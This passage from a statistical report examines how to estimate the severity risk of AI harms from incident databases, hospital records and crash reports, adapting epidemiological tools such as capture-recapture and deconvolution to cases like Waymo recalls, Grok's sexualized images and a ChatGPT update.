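Multipliers are probably the most practical of these methods for injuries. Suppose a group of hospitals finds 40 poisonings that followed a chatbot's advice, and four of them are in an incident database. This suggests that the database captures about 10% of such cases, so 60 poisonings in the database would imply about 600 in total. But with only four matches, the 95% interval for that share is about 3% to 24%, and the total could be between about 250 and 2,100. The hospitals would also need separate multipliers for mild and severe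 poisonings, because using the same one for both would leave the estimated share of poisonings that are severe unchanged.

Surveys suit common harms better. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are widespread, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, or too private for anyone to report. A survey of 10,000 people could measure a harm that affects 1% of them to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if a harm affects one person in 100,000, the survey would probably include no victims, and if 0.1% of respondents ticked the wrong box, it would record ten false ones. Surveys also can't reach people who have died, so researchers would need death records to count fatal harms.

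Lipsitch and colleagues particularly value studies that follow people from before they fall ill, because an outcome that hasn't happened yet can't affect who enters the data. They think a small, carefully designed study may be less biased and more precise than a large database that officials compiled for other reasons. Driverless taxi fleets already come close to this design, since the operator knows about every car and every mile before any crash. The hypothetical chatbot that answered questions about medicines had one severe outcome per million conversations, so researchers would have to follow ten million conversations to expect ten. They could limit the study to people at higher risk, such as those asking about large doses, but the result would apply only to that group.

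An easier step would be to record how each case came to light. Lipsitch and colleagues suggest this for outbreaks, where a case may enter the data through a hospital, a funeral or contact tracing. An AI incident database could note whether each event was found through a lawsuit, a viral post or a company's routine report. Analysts could then estimate the severity risk from the routine reports alone, because those are less likely to depend on how badly the event turned out.

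Selective reporting can also distort comparisons between products. Suppose two chatbots, one famous and one obscure, both have a severity risk of 10%. Journalists follow the famous one closely, so the database captures 90% of its severe events and 40% of its milder ones. For the obscure one, it captures only 50% and 5%. The observed severity risks are then 20% for the famous chatbot and 53% for the obscure one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study comparing AI incidents with companies' financial filings, cautions that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so this kind of error is quite likely.

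### Can overlapping databases reveal what both missed?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same idea, called *capture-recapture*, to two lists of patients. If the first list has $n_1$ cases, the second has $n_2$, and $m$ cases are on both, then the first list seems to cover a share $m/n_2$ of all cases. The estimated total is

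$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This method can be applied to AI harms without a new survey, because several databases already cover the field. But its formula assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second, and two databases that draw on the same newspapers badly violate this assumption.

Suppose that newspapers cover 280 of the 1,000 events in the earlier example, including all 100 severe ones. Two databases each pick up a random half of the covered events. Each then has 140 events, and they share 70, so the formula gives

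$$\hat N = \frac{140 \times 140}{70} = 280.$$

The method correctly estimates the number of events that reached the newspapers but misses the other 720. Each database appears to cover half of all harmful events when it covers only 14%. The same calculation gives 100 severe events, so the estimated severity risk is still 36%.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. The AIID and AIAAIC, which both rely on public submissions, probably overlap too. In May 2024 the AIID had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). If 400 incidents had appeared in both databases, capture-recapture would have put the total at about 1,500, far below the usage-based estimate for 2024 of 2.4 million bad chatbot conversations about self-harm in the United States alone.

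A third news database would let analysts allow for some dependence between pairs of databases, but they still couldn't count events that had no chance of appearing in any of the three.

Matching the entries is difficult too. If analysts fail to recognize a fifth of the 70 shared events, the estimate rises from 280 to 350. They are likely to miss matches when one database splits an incident into several entries and another combines many incidents into one. Published totals often don't help analysts count the shared incidents. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates and counted each incident under one source, so these totals don't show how many incidents appeared in more than one database.

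Capture-recapture would be more useful with sources that find harm in different ways, such as a news database and hospital records. Even those are not fully independent, because serious injuries are more likely to appear in both. This dependence makes the estimated total too low, so analysts should treat the result as a minimum.

### The AIID against mandatory crash reports

California's mandatory DMV crash reports allow a more direct test of a news database. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents and found that the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, or 0.199 at best when one series was shifted in time. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

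They also sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and well-controlled incidents. They did this separately for each of the two sources and checked how often the phases matched.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Months in the same phase | 15.3%, compared with 9.7% expected by chance |
| Cohen's kappa for the phases | 0.062 |
| Abrupt changes in the series | 3 in the AIID, 5 at the DMV, 2 of them in common |

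Even without the evidence from the time shifts, late reporting is unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues count vehicle incidents by the date they happened, so a late report still goes into the right month. Delay can therefore lower the counts only for recent months, and most of the months compared were years old. Their delay curve implies that about 7% of incidents are still missing after two years.

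The gap is far larger than 7%. The DMV data contain 793 collision reports, or roughly ten a month, while the AIID averaged about 0.8 vehicle incidents a month between December 2020 and November 2024. The AIID had at most about 8% as many incidents as the DMV had collisions. Its coverage of California's collisions must be even lower, because some of its incidents happened elsewhere or involved Teslas under human supervision. Most of the missing collisions are probably minor and will never make the news, so a nowcast could not add them.

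The way the two series changed after one major event also suggests a coverage problem. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell to almost none, from six to eight a month. In the AIID, average vehicle risk rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. But the rise was probably only about two incidents, and chance could easily explain it. The safer conclusion is that the AIID failed to show a large fall in collisions.

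With so few AIID incidents a month, even unbiased reporting would produce a fairly low correlation. If the AIID recorded a random 8% of California's collisions, and the DMV count averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, the expected correlation would be about 0.42. If half of the AIID's incidents came from outside California, it would fall to about 0.22. The observed correlation of 0.123 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so a small, unbiased sample mixed with incidents from elsewhere could have produced it.

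Agreement between the two sources' phases was also unlikely to be high. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of months, which automatically put those months in the first phase, while the DMV had no months in that phase. The sources could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. They agreed in about 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

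A better test would check whether each of the 793 DMV crash reports has a match in the AIID. Researchers could then calculate completeness separately for crashes with and without injuries. This would give $q_S$ and $q_M$ directly, at least for California, and would avoid the problem of geography.

People can learn more from reading the AIID's reports than from its monthly counts. Abraham and colleagues set aside incidents involving Teslas and those outside California, then used the remaining reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise began operating in the state and when Cruise stopped. They argue that a panel of experts could do this for other kinds of AI. Waymo and Cruise were a fairly easy case, however, because their histories were already well known. The analysis also identified when deployment changed but did not measure whether the cars had become safer per mile.

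A database can also include an event but miss its severity. Abraham and colleagues graded the 75 vehicle incidents using an existing AIID field. None received the top grade, "Severe", even though known incidents included a Tesla driver's death in 2016 and a pedestrian's death in 2018. They suspect that the field measures regulatory or social impact instead of injury. An analyst who treated it as a measure of injury would calculate a severity risk of zero.

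With the same grades, the number of incidents showed almost no trend, but the total weighted by severity rose slightly ($p = 0.078$). Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious. Journalists may also have stopped covering minor crashes as driverless cars have become familiar, which would raise the average severity of recorded incidents even if crashes were not becoming more serious.

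### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its appearance in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to collect the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

Fairly small differences at each step can add up to a large bias. If severe events have a 95% chance of passing each of six steps and milder ones have a 70% chance, 74% of severe events and 12% of milder ones reach the database. A true severity risk of 10% would then appear as 41%.

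The events most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and their victims speak English and have the means to complain. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

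Slow harms also often don't fit the databases' definitions. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They point out that both databases define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC's definition adds that it should be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking, or growing isolation over months of chatbot use, involves no such event. These harms are mostly absent from both the numerator and the denominator of a severity risk, so the estimate mainly describes sudden harms.

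The same selection affects which kinds of harm look most common. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most frequent cause of the incidents they studied, with 198 cases, many of which involved deepfakes. They warn that the databases may contain too many deepfakes because the public understands them well and finds them sensational. Developers have little reason to publicize problems they find during testing, and some people have good reason to hide their use of AI at work or school.

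Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their incidents involving children. Sexualization, including fake nude images, was the main harm to the child in 316 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. They caution against concluding that sexualization is the more common harm, because dependence develops in private and rarely produces an event that anyone would report. A fake nude image circulating around a school is much easier for a journalist to describe.

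Journalists and editors also combine events. The AIID has a single entry for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports on such investigations often don't give enough detail to separate the crashes. Here even severe events are undercounted, so analysts can't assume that a database captures every death.

### When attention changes

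Media attention to AI changes quickly, so analysts can't estimate its effect on reporting once and apply the same correction throughout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses how insurers could price AI risks, describes two opposing effects on the AIID. When people pay more attention to AI, which tends to happen as its use grows, they report more incidents. But as AI becomes routine, a single failure is less newsworthy and more incidents go unreported. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, but it doesn't measure either one.

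These effects probably don't apply equally to severe and milder events. A chatbot's rude answer might have been news in 2023 but not in 2026, while a death would probably be news in both years. In the example at the start, if journalists lost interest and reporting of milder events fell from two-fifths back to a fifth, the observed severity risk would rise from 22% to 36% even if the product had not become more dangerous.

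Abraham and colleagues used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate the effect of attention on deepfake incidents. In months when searches were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 1.88 times as high, after allowing for time and the availability of deepfake tools. The effect was not statistically significant ($p = 0.121$), and the 95% interval, from about 0.85 to 4.2, is consistent with anything from a slight decrease to a fourfold increase.

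Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because incidents also cause searches. When fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, many people presumably searched for "deepfake" because of them. If a real wave of harm increases both searches and incidents, adjusting for searches removes part of the harm the analyst wants to measure. A measure of interest in AI that deepfake incidents don't affect, such as coverage of new product launches, might be safer, but it would also track less closely how eagerly journalists were looking for deepfakes.

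For vehicles, Abraham and colleagues did not adjust for media attention because, they argue, spikes in coverage are brief and don't systematically bias reporting. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the rise recorded in the AIID after Cruise stopped driving.

A few contributors can also change what gets recorded. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received by 2026. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors. If one of them took up a new subject or stopped contributing, the number of recorded incidents could change noticeably even if news coverage stayed the same. Since the AIID publishes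 who submitted each report, analysts could remove the most active contributors one at a time and check whether the trend remains.

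## Harm rates that change while reports are still arriving

The delay-adjusted estimator assumes a constant severity risk, but that risk can change overnight when an AI developer replaces a model, adds a safeguard, or opens the product to new users. Events from before the change have had longer to turn severe, so they have too much influence on the estimate.

In the four-month example, harmful events numbered 100, 200, 400 and 800, and the severity risk stayed at 10%. If an update halves the risk to 5% for events from month three on, an analyst should expect 36 severe outcomes by the end of month four instead of 46: 10 from month one's events, 16 from month two's and 10 from month three's. Dividing 36 by the same 460 weighted events gives an estimate of 7.8%, which is a fall of 2.2 percentage points when the risk for new events has fallen by 5.

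Waiting for more data doesn't always help. Qu and colleagues simulated a 200-day outbreak in which the fatality risk rose to 10% by day 80 and then fell below 2%, as it might after doctors find a treatment. The delay-adjusted estimator largely missed the fall.

### Counting only recent outcomes

An obvious remedy is to count only the latest severe outcomes instead of all of them since the start. Write $c_t$ for the harmful events in month $t$, $d_t$ for the severe outcomes that occur in month $t$, and $p_t$ for the severity risk of that month's events. Write $f_k$ for the probability that a severe outcome comes $k$ months after its event. Epidemiologists mostly use one of two ratios:

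$$\text{lagged ratio} = \frac{d_t}{c_{t-\ell}}, \qquad \text{convolutional ratio} = \frac{d_t}{\sum_k c_{t-k}\,f_k}.$$

The lagged ratio divides this month's severe outcomes by the events of $\ell$ months ago, as if every outcome took exactly that long. The convolutional ratio divides them by a sum of earlier months' events, weighted by the delay distribution. Overton, Webb and colleagues (2022), in *Novel methods for estimating the instantaneous and overall COVID-19 case fatality risk*, used such estimates to track the CFR in English care homes by day and by week.

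The table below continues the example for two more months, with events still doubling. The average delay is 1.7 months, so the lagged ratio uses a lag of two months.

| Month | True risk of new events | Delay-adjusted, all outcomes so far | Convolutional ratio | Lagged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 7.8% | 6.4% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 5% | 5.7% | 5% | 7% |

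No method detects the update in month three, because none of the new version's events has had time to turn severe. The convolutional ratio gives the correct rate in month six, when the last outcomes from the old version have arrived. The lagged ratio stays at 7% as long as events keep doubling.

In *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, a dissertation based partly on joint work with Addison Hu, Alyssa Bilinski, Daniel McDonald and Ryan Tibshirani, Jeremy Goldwasser derives formulas for these errors. If the analyst knows the true delay distribution, the bias of the convolutional ratio is

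$$\text{Bias}_f = \sum_k w_k\,(p_{t-k}-p_t), \qquad w_k = \frac{c_{t-k}\,f_k}{\sum_j c_{t-j}\,f_j}.$$

The bias is a weighted average of the past risk minus the present risk. A past month gets a large weight if it had many events and its severe outcomes tend to arrive now. In month four of the example, month three has a weight of 71%, month two 21% and month one 7%. The risk was 5 percentage points higher in the first two months, which together have about 29% of the weight, so the bias is about 29% of 5 points, or 1.4 points. This explains the 6.4% in the table.

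The ratio is unbiased if the risk has not changed. If the risk has changed, the ratio always lags behind the change, so it is too high after a fall and too low after a rise. Long delays make this worse because they give more weight to the distant past.

The convolutional ratio's error also grows when event counts are falling. Reversing the example gives monthly counts of 800, 400, 200 and 100. If the risk again drops from 10% to 5% in month three, the ratio in month four is 8.7% instead of 6.4%, because most of the recent outcomes come from the large early months. A developer who restricts a dangerous feature may well reduce both the number of events and the risk at the same time. The ratio would then greatly understate how much the safeguard had lowered the risk.

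The second result covers a wrong delay distribution. If the analyst uses $g$ when the truth is $f$, then

$$\text{Bias}_g = A\,\text{Bias}_f + p_t\,(A-1), \qquad A = \frac{\sum_j c_{t-j}\,f_j}{\sum_j c_{t-j}\,g_j}.$$

$A$ is the right denominator divided by the one the analyst used. For the two-month lag in month four, $A$ is 280/200, or 1.4. The bias is $1.4 \times 1.4 + 5 \times 0.4$, or about 4 percentage points, which gives the 9% in the table. With a one-month lag, $A$ is 0.7 and the ratio is 4.5%, which is quite close to the truth only by luck, because the outdated risk pushes the estimate up while the short lag pushes it down.

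Goldwasser draws rules of thumb from this formula. The lagged ratio tends to be too high while events are rising quickly, drops when they fall quickly, and can jump once they level out after a fall, even if the true risk never changes.

### The false alarm after Omicron

Goldwasser tested both ratios on US COVID-19 data from November 2020 to December 2022, using hospital admissions as the earlier event and deaths as the later one. Nobody knows the true risk of death after admission, so he approximated it from a survey of 601 hospitals and adjusted for patients who died elsewhere.

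In the summer of 2021 the Delta variant made the disease deadlier, but both ratios were slow to rise. The largest error came in the spring of 2022, after the first Omicron surge. Daily admissions fell from more than 20,000 in mid-January to 1,500 by 1 April. The risk of death stayed near 15% until April and then fell to 9% over two months, but both ratios rose. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* puts the lagged ratio about 50% above the true values in this period. The gap was even wider when the lagged ratio peaked at close to 30%.

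The delay caused most of the rise. People admitted to hospital at the January peak were still appearing in the death counts, and the lagged ratio divided their deaths by the much smaller number of admissions 20 days earlier. When Goldwasser simulated deaths with a constant risk of 10% and an average delay of 24 days, the lagged ratio still reached 15%.

The death counts used dates of report instead of dates of death, which lengthened the delays and increased the bias. AI incident data often have the same defect, because a death may enter the record only when a family sues.

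AI harms can also surge and stop faster than an epidemic. On 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports a researcher's 24-hour count of about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total of about 3 million from a sample of 20,000 images, according to The Decoder. X first restricted the feature on 8 January, and *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports further restrictions the following week.

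If those restrictions worked, there were far fewer new victims in spring than in early January. Some January victims may have suffered their worst consequences months later, such as losing a job or harming themselves. A lagged ratio for April or May would divide those outcomes by a small number of recent images, making Grok's images seem much more harmful than before even though the problem was under control.

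### Estimating a risk for every month

*Deconvolution* estimates the whole history of the risk at once, instead of assuming that it stood still over the recent past. The expected number of severe outcomes in month $t$ is

$$\mu_t = \sum_k c_{t-k}\,f_k\,p_{t-k},$$

and the analyst looks for the series of risks that best explains all the monthly counts.

In the example, month two has five severe outcomes, all from month one's 100 events. Half of all severe outcomes occur one month after the event, so the risk in month one was 5/50, or 10%. Month three has 13 severe outcomes. Three come from month one and ten from month two, which implies a risk of 10% in month two. Month four has 18, of which eight come from the first two months. The other ten come from month three's 400 events and imply a risk of 10/200, or 5%. The estimates now show the full effect of the update, a drop from 10% to 5%. The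 risk in month four is still unknown because none of that month's events has had time to become severe.

Real counts contain chance variation, which makes this calculation unstable. Two extra outcomes in month two would have raised the first estimate from 10% to 14%. Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution*, therefore add a penalty for changes in the risk. In its simplest form, their method chooses the risks that minimize

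$$\sum_t\left(\mu_t-d_t\log\mu_t\right)+\lambda\sum_t|p_t-p_{t-1}|.$$

The first sum measures how badly the risks fit the observed outcomes, assuming the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The second adds up the changes from one period to the next. A large $\lambda$ gives a nearly constant risk, and a small one lets the estimates follow random fluctuations. The chosen $\lambda$ is the one that best predicts death counts left out of the fit.

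This penalty tends to produce flat stretches with a few sudden jumps, which seems to describe software releases well. Qu and colleagues had proposed the same penalty with a squared-error fit. Goldwasser and colleagues also allow smoother curves, and when they estimate the current risk, they further smooth the latest values, which are based on very few outcomes.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested deconvolution on simulated deaths, generated from real hospital admissions in the 50 states and the whole country. In retrospective estimates over the full period, its average error was about 15% lower than the convolutional ratio's and 55% lower than the lagged ratio's. The average errors were about 0.7 percentage points for deconvolution, 0.8 for the convolutional ratio and 1.7 for the lagged ratio.

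A regulator who wants to know the current risk has only the data available so far. Under that restriction, *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* reports errors of 1.9 to 2.0 points for deconvolution, 2.3 for the convolutional ratio and 2.7 for the lagged ratio. Deconvolution's error was 11–17% lower than the convolutional ratio's and 24–29% lower than the lagged ratio's. In these comparisons, deconvolution and the convolutional ratio used the true delay distribution. Deconvolution kept its advantage when the assumed average delay was up to five days too long or too short, but for AI harms the assumed delay could be off by many months.

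The method doesn't yet provide confidence intervals. It needs a delay distribution and the numbers of harmful events and severe outcomes in each period, both counted by the date they happened. Above all, it needs many severe outcomes. *Time-dependent risk of COVID-19 death with overwhelmed health-care capacity in Japan, 2020–2022* reports that 42 deaths in one year among patients aged 40–49 were too few for a stable estimate of how their risk changed.

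The AI Incident Database has too few vehicle incidents to meet this standard, with only 75 of any severity in more than ten years. With data this sparse, the $\lambda$ selected for deconvolution would probably be large, and the estimated risk would be almost constant. Deconvolution would then have the same weakness as the original estimator, and a reader could mistake the flat line for evidence that the risk had not changed. Companies' internal logs and crash reports to regulators are more promising, as long as somebody also records the outcomes.

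### One version at a time

AI analysts have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because a developer knows when it released an update. They don't have to search for the date on which the risk changed. If each record names the version, they can apply the delay-adjusted estimator to each version separately:

$$\hat p_v = \frac{D_v}{\sum_i c_{v,i}\,F(t-i)},$$

where $D_v$ counts the severe outcomes so far from version $v$'s events and $c_{v,i}$ counts its events in month $i$. The version has to be the one in use when the harmful event happened. If a user falls ill in May and dies in July, after a June update, the death belongs to the May version.

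In the example, the old version has 26 severe outcomes and 260 weighted events, and the new version has 10 severe outcomes and 200 weighted events. The estimates of 10% and 5% are both correct, but the 95% interval for the new version runs from about 2.5% to 8.6%. That is wide for a product with 1,200 harmful events since the update, 800 of which are too recent to count. The difference between the versions is barely statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, an analyst would need about 430 weighted events from each version.

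Without version labels, the release date alone can still separate the two versions' risks. The 18 outcomes up to the end of month three all come from the old version, so its risk is 18/180, or 10%. At that risk, the old version accounts for eight of the 18 outcomes in month four, and the other ten again give a risk of 5% for the new version. The interval is wider, at roughly 0.5% to 9.5%, because nobody knows which ten outcomes came from the new version.

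This works only if everyone switches on the same day. Waymo's recall of its robotaxis for passing stopped school buses shows that a change can instead be spread over days or weeks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behavior to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its vehicles predict what other road users will do. Some vehicles stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it, and drove on. Waymo deployed the release broadly only in mid-September, knew of a first case on 22 September, and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the behavior.

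A violation on 10 November could therefore have come from a car with or without the fix. Waymo can tell which because it knows what software each of its vehicles has, but outsiders usually can't. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening record of the agency's investigation, lists the product as the "5th Generation" driving system, a name that covers releases going back to at least March 2022.

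The fix did not end the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, some of them after the update. In one, on 12 January, the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Even a record of the exact software release would not show that a human answer had led to the violation.

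The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its...* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the recall had worked, partly because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025. The agency is right to ask, but a majority of incidents after the fix doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year. If the incidents had been split equally between the two periods, the daily rate would have fallen by about 80%. The true change is hard to judge without knowing the miles driven near school buses, because schools were closed for part of that year, Waymo was driving more miles, and the school district was watching closely.

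An earlier Waymo recall shows how long it can take to confirm that a new version is safer. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's vehicles had at least 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that a software release on 7 November 2024 made such collisions much less likely, and that every vehicle had it by 26 December. Waymo filed the recall only in May 2025, so an analyst who used the recall date as the date of the change would be about six months late.

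The 16 collisions amount to about two every three months. At that rate, one would expect about three more between 26 December and the recall filing on 12 May, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So more than four months without a collision would be only moderately good evidence of improvement (somewhat better if the fleet was growing). By then the developer may have released several newer versions.

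Chatbot versions can be even harder to identify. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model but kept the name GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the two versions gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, but a user, a lawyer or a journalist would probably write "GPT-5" for both. OpenAI had also begun switching sensitive conversations to safer models, so the model a user selected may not be the one that answered.

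In difficult tests involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the update cut the share of unacceptable responses from 73% to 7%, a drop of 90%. OpenAI estimates a drop of 65% in real conversations about mental health. But the new version did slightly worse in tests on extremism and gave wrong answers to 52% of a set of factual questions, up from 49%. Because an update can reduce one kind of harm without reducing others, each kind needs its own estimate.

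Versions are also harder to compare if they have different users. A developer may give a new model to paying customers first, or send new driving software to a city with easier roads. The estimated harm rates then differ partly because the users or conditions differ. Randomly assigning users to versions during a gradual rollout would largely solve this, and developers are well placed to do it.

### One defect can harm many people at once

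All these methods treat the outcomes of different cases as independent. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this reasonable for patients, since one person's death seldom affects whether another dies. They mention that in a small hospital with scarce resources, a death may free up care for someone else, but this hardly matters across a whole state.

Software failures are different because every copy has the same defect. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Similarly, a chatbot update that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine may recommend the same dose to everyone who asks. Whether most of them are badly hurt or most are fine depends on the medicine.

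A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose harmful events come in groups of $m$ that share a defect, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0, the outcomes are independent. If it is 1, either every event in the group turns severe or none does. The variance of the estimated severity risk is then larger than for independent events by a factor of

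$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of events by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent events that would provide as much information. The table applies this to the original example, where 46 severe outcomes among 460 weighted events give an estimate of 10%.

| Events per defect | Correlation | Variance factor | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
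| 1 | – | 1 | 460 | 7.5% to 13% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 317 | 7.0% to 14% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 164 | 6.0% to 15% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 77 | 4.6% to 18% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 22 | 1.9% to 27% |

Even a weak correlation matters when one defect affects many people. With an average risk of 10%, a correlation of 0.05 means that the risk typically differs from one defect to another by about 7 percentage points, which doesn't seem extreme. The last two rows are probably still too optimistic, because 460 events in groups of 100 come from only about five defects, too few to measure the variation between defects well.

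Correlation also makes a record with no severe outcomes less reassuring. For the product with 100 harmful events and a factor of underestimation of 0.66, the earlier upper bound on the severity risk was 4.5%. If those events came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the bound would rise to about 12%.

Epidemiologists sometimes need a similar correction. In the real-time simulations in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, Goldwasser used a beta-binomial distribution because the reported death counts varied more than independent deaths would. The variance of this distribution has the same inflation factor. Much of the extra variation came from irregular reporting, whereas in AI data it could come from the harm itself.

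To apply the correction, an analyst must know which events share a defect. Recall numbers link such events for some vehicle faults, and a developer's internal bug reports could do the same for chatbots. The analyst can then recalculate the estimate many times, each time drawing defects at random with all their events, instead of drawing single events, and use the spread of the results as the interval. This method needs at least a few dozen defects to work well.

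The right sample size also depends on the question. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations are fairly informative about how often the faulty release broke the law. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the expected number of citations would be about 6 to 21. But they all came from one release, so they provide very little evidence about how likely the next release is to introduce a fault of this kind. For that question, the sample is one defect, and the 95% interval for the expected number of such defects in a similar period is about 0.03 to 5.6.
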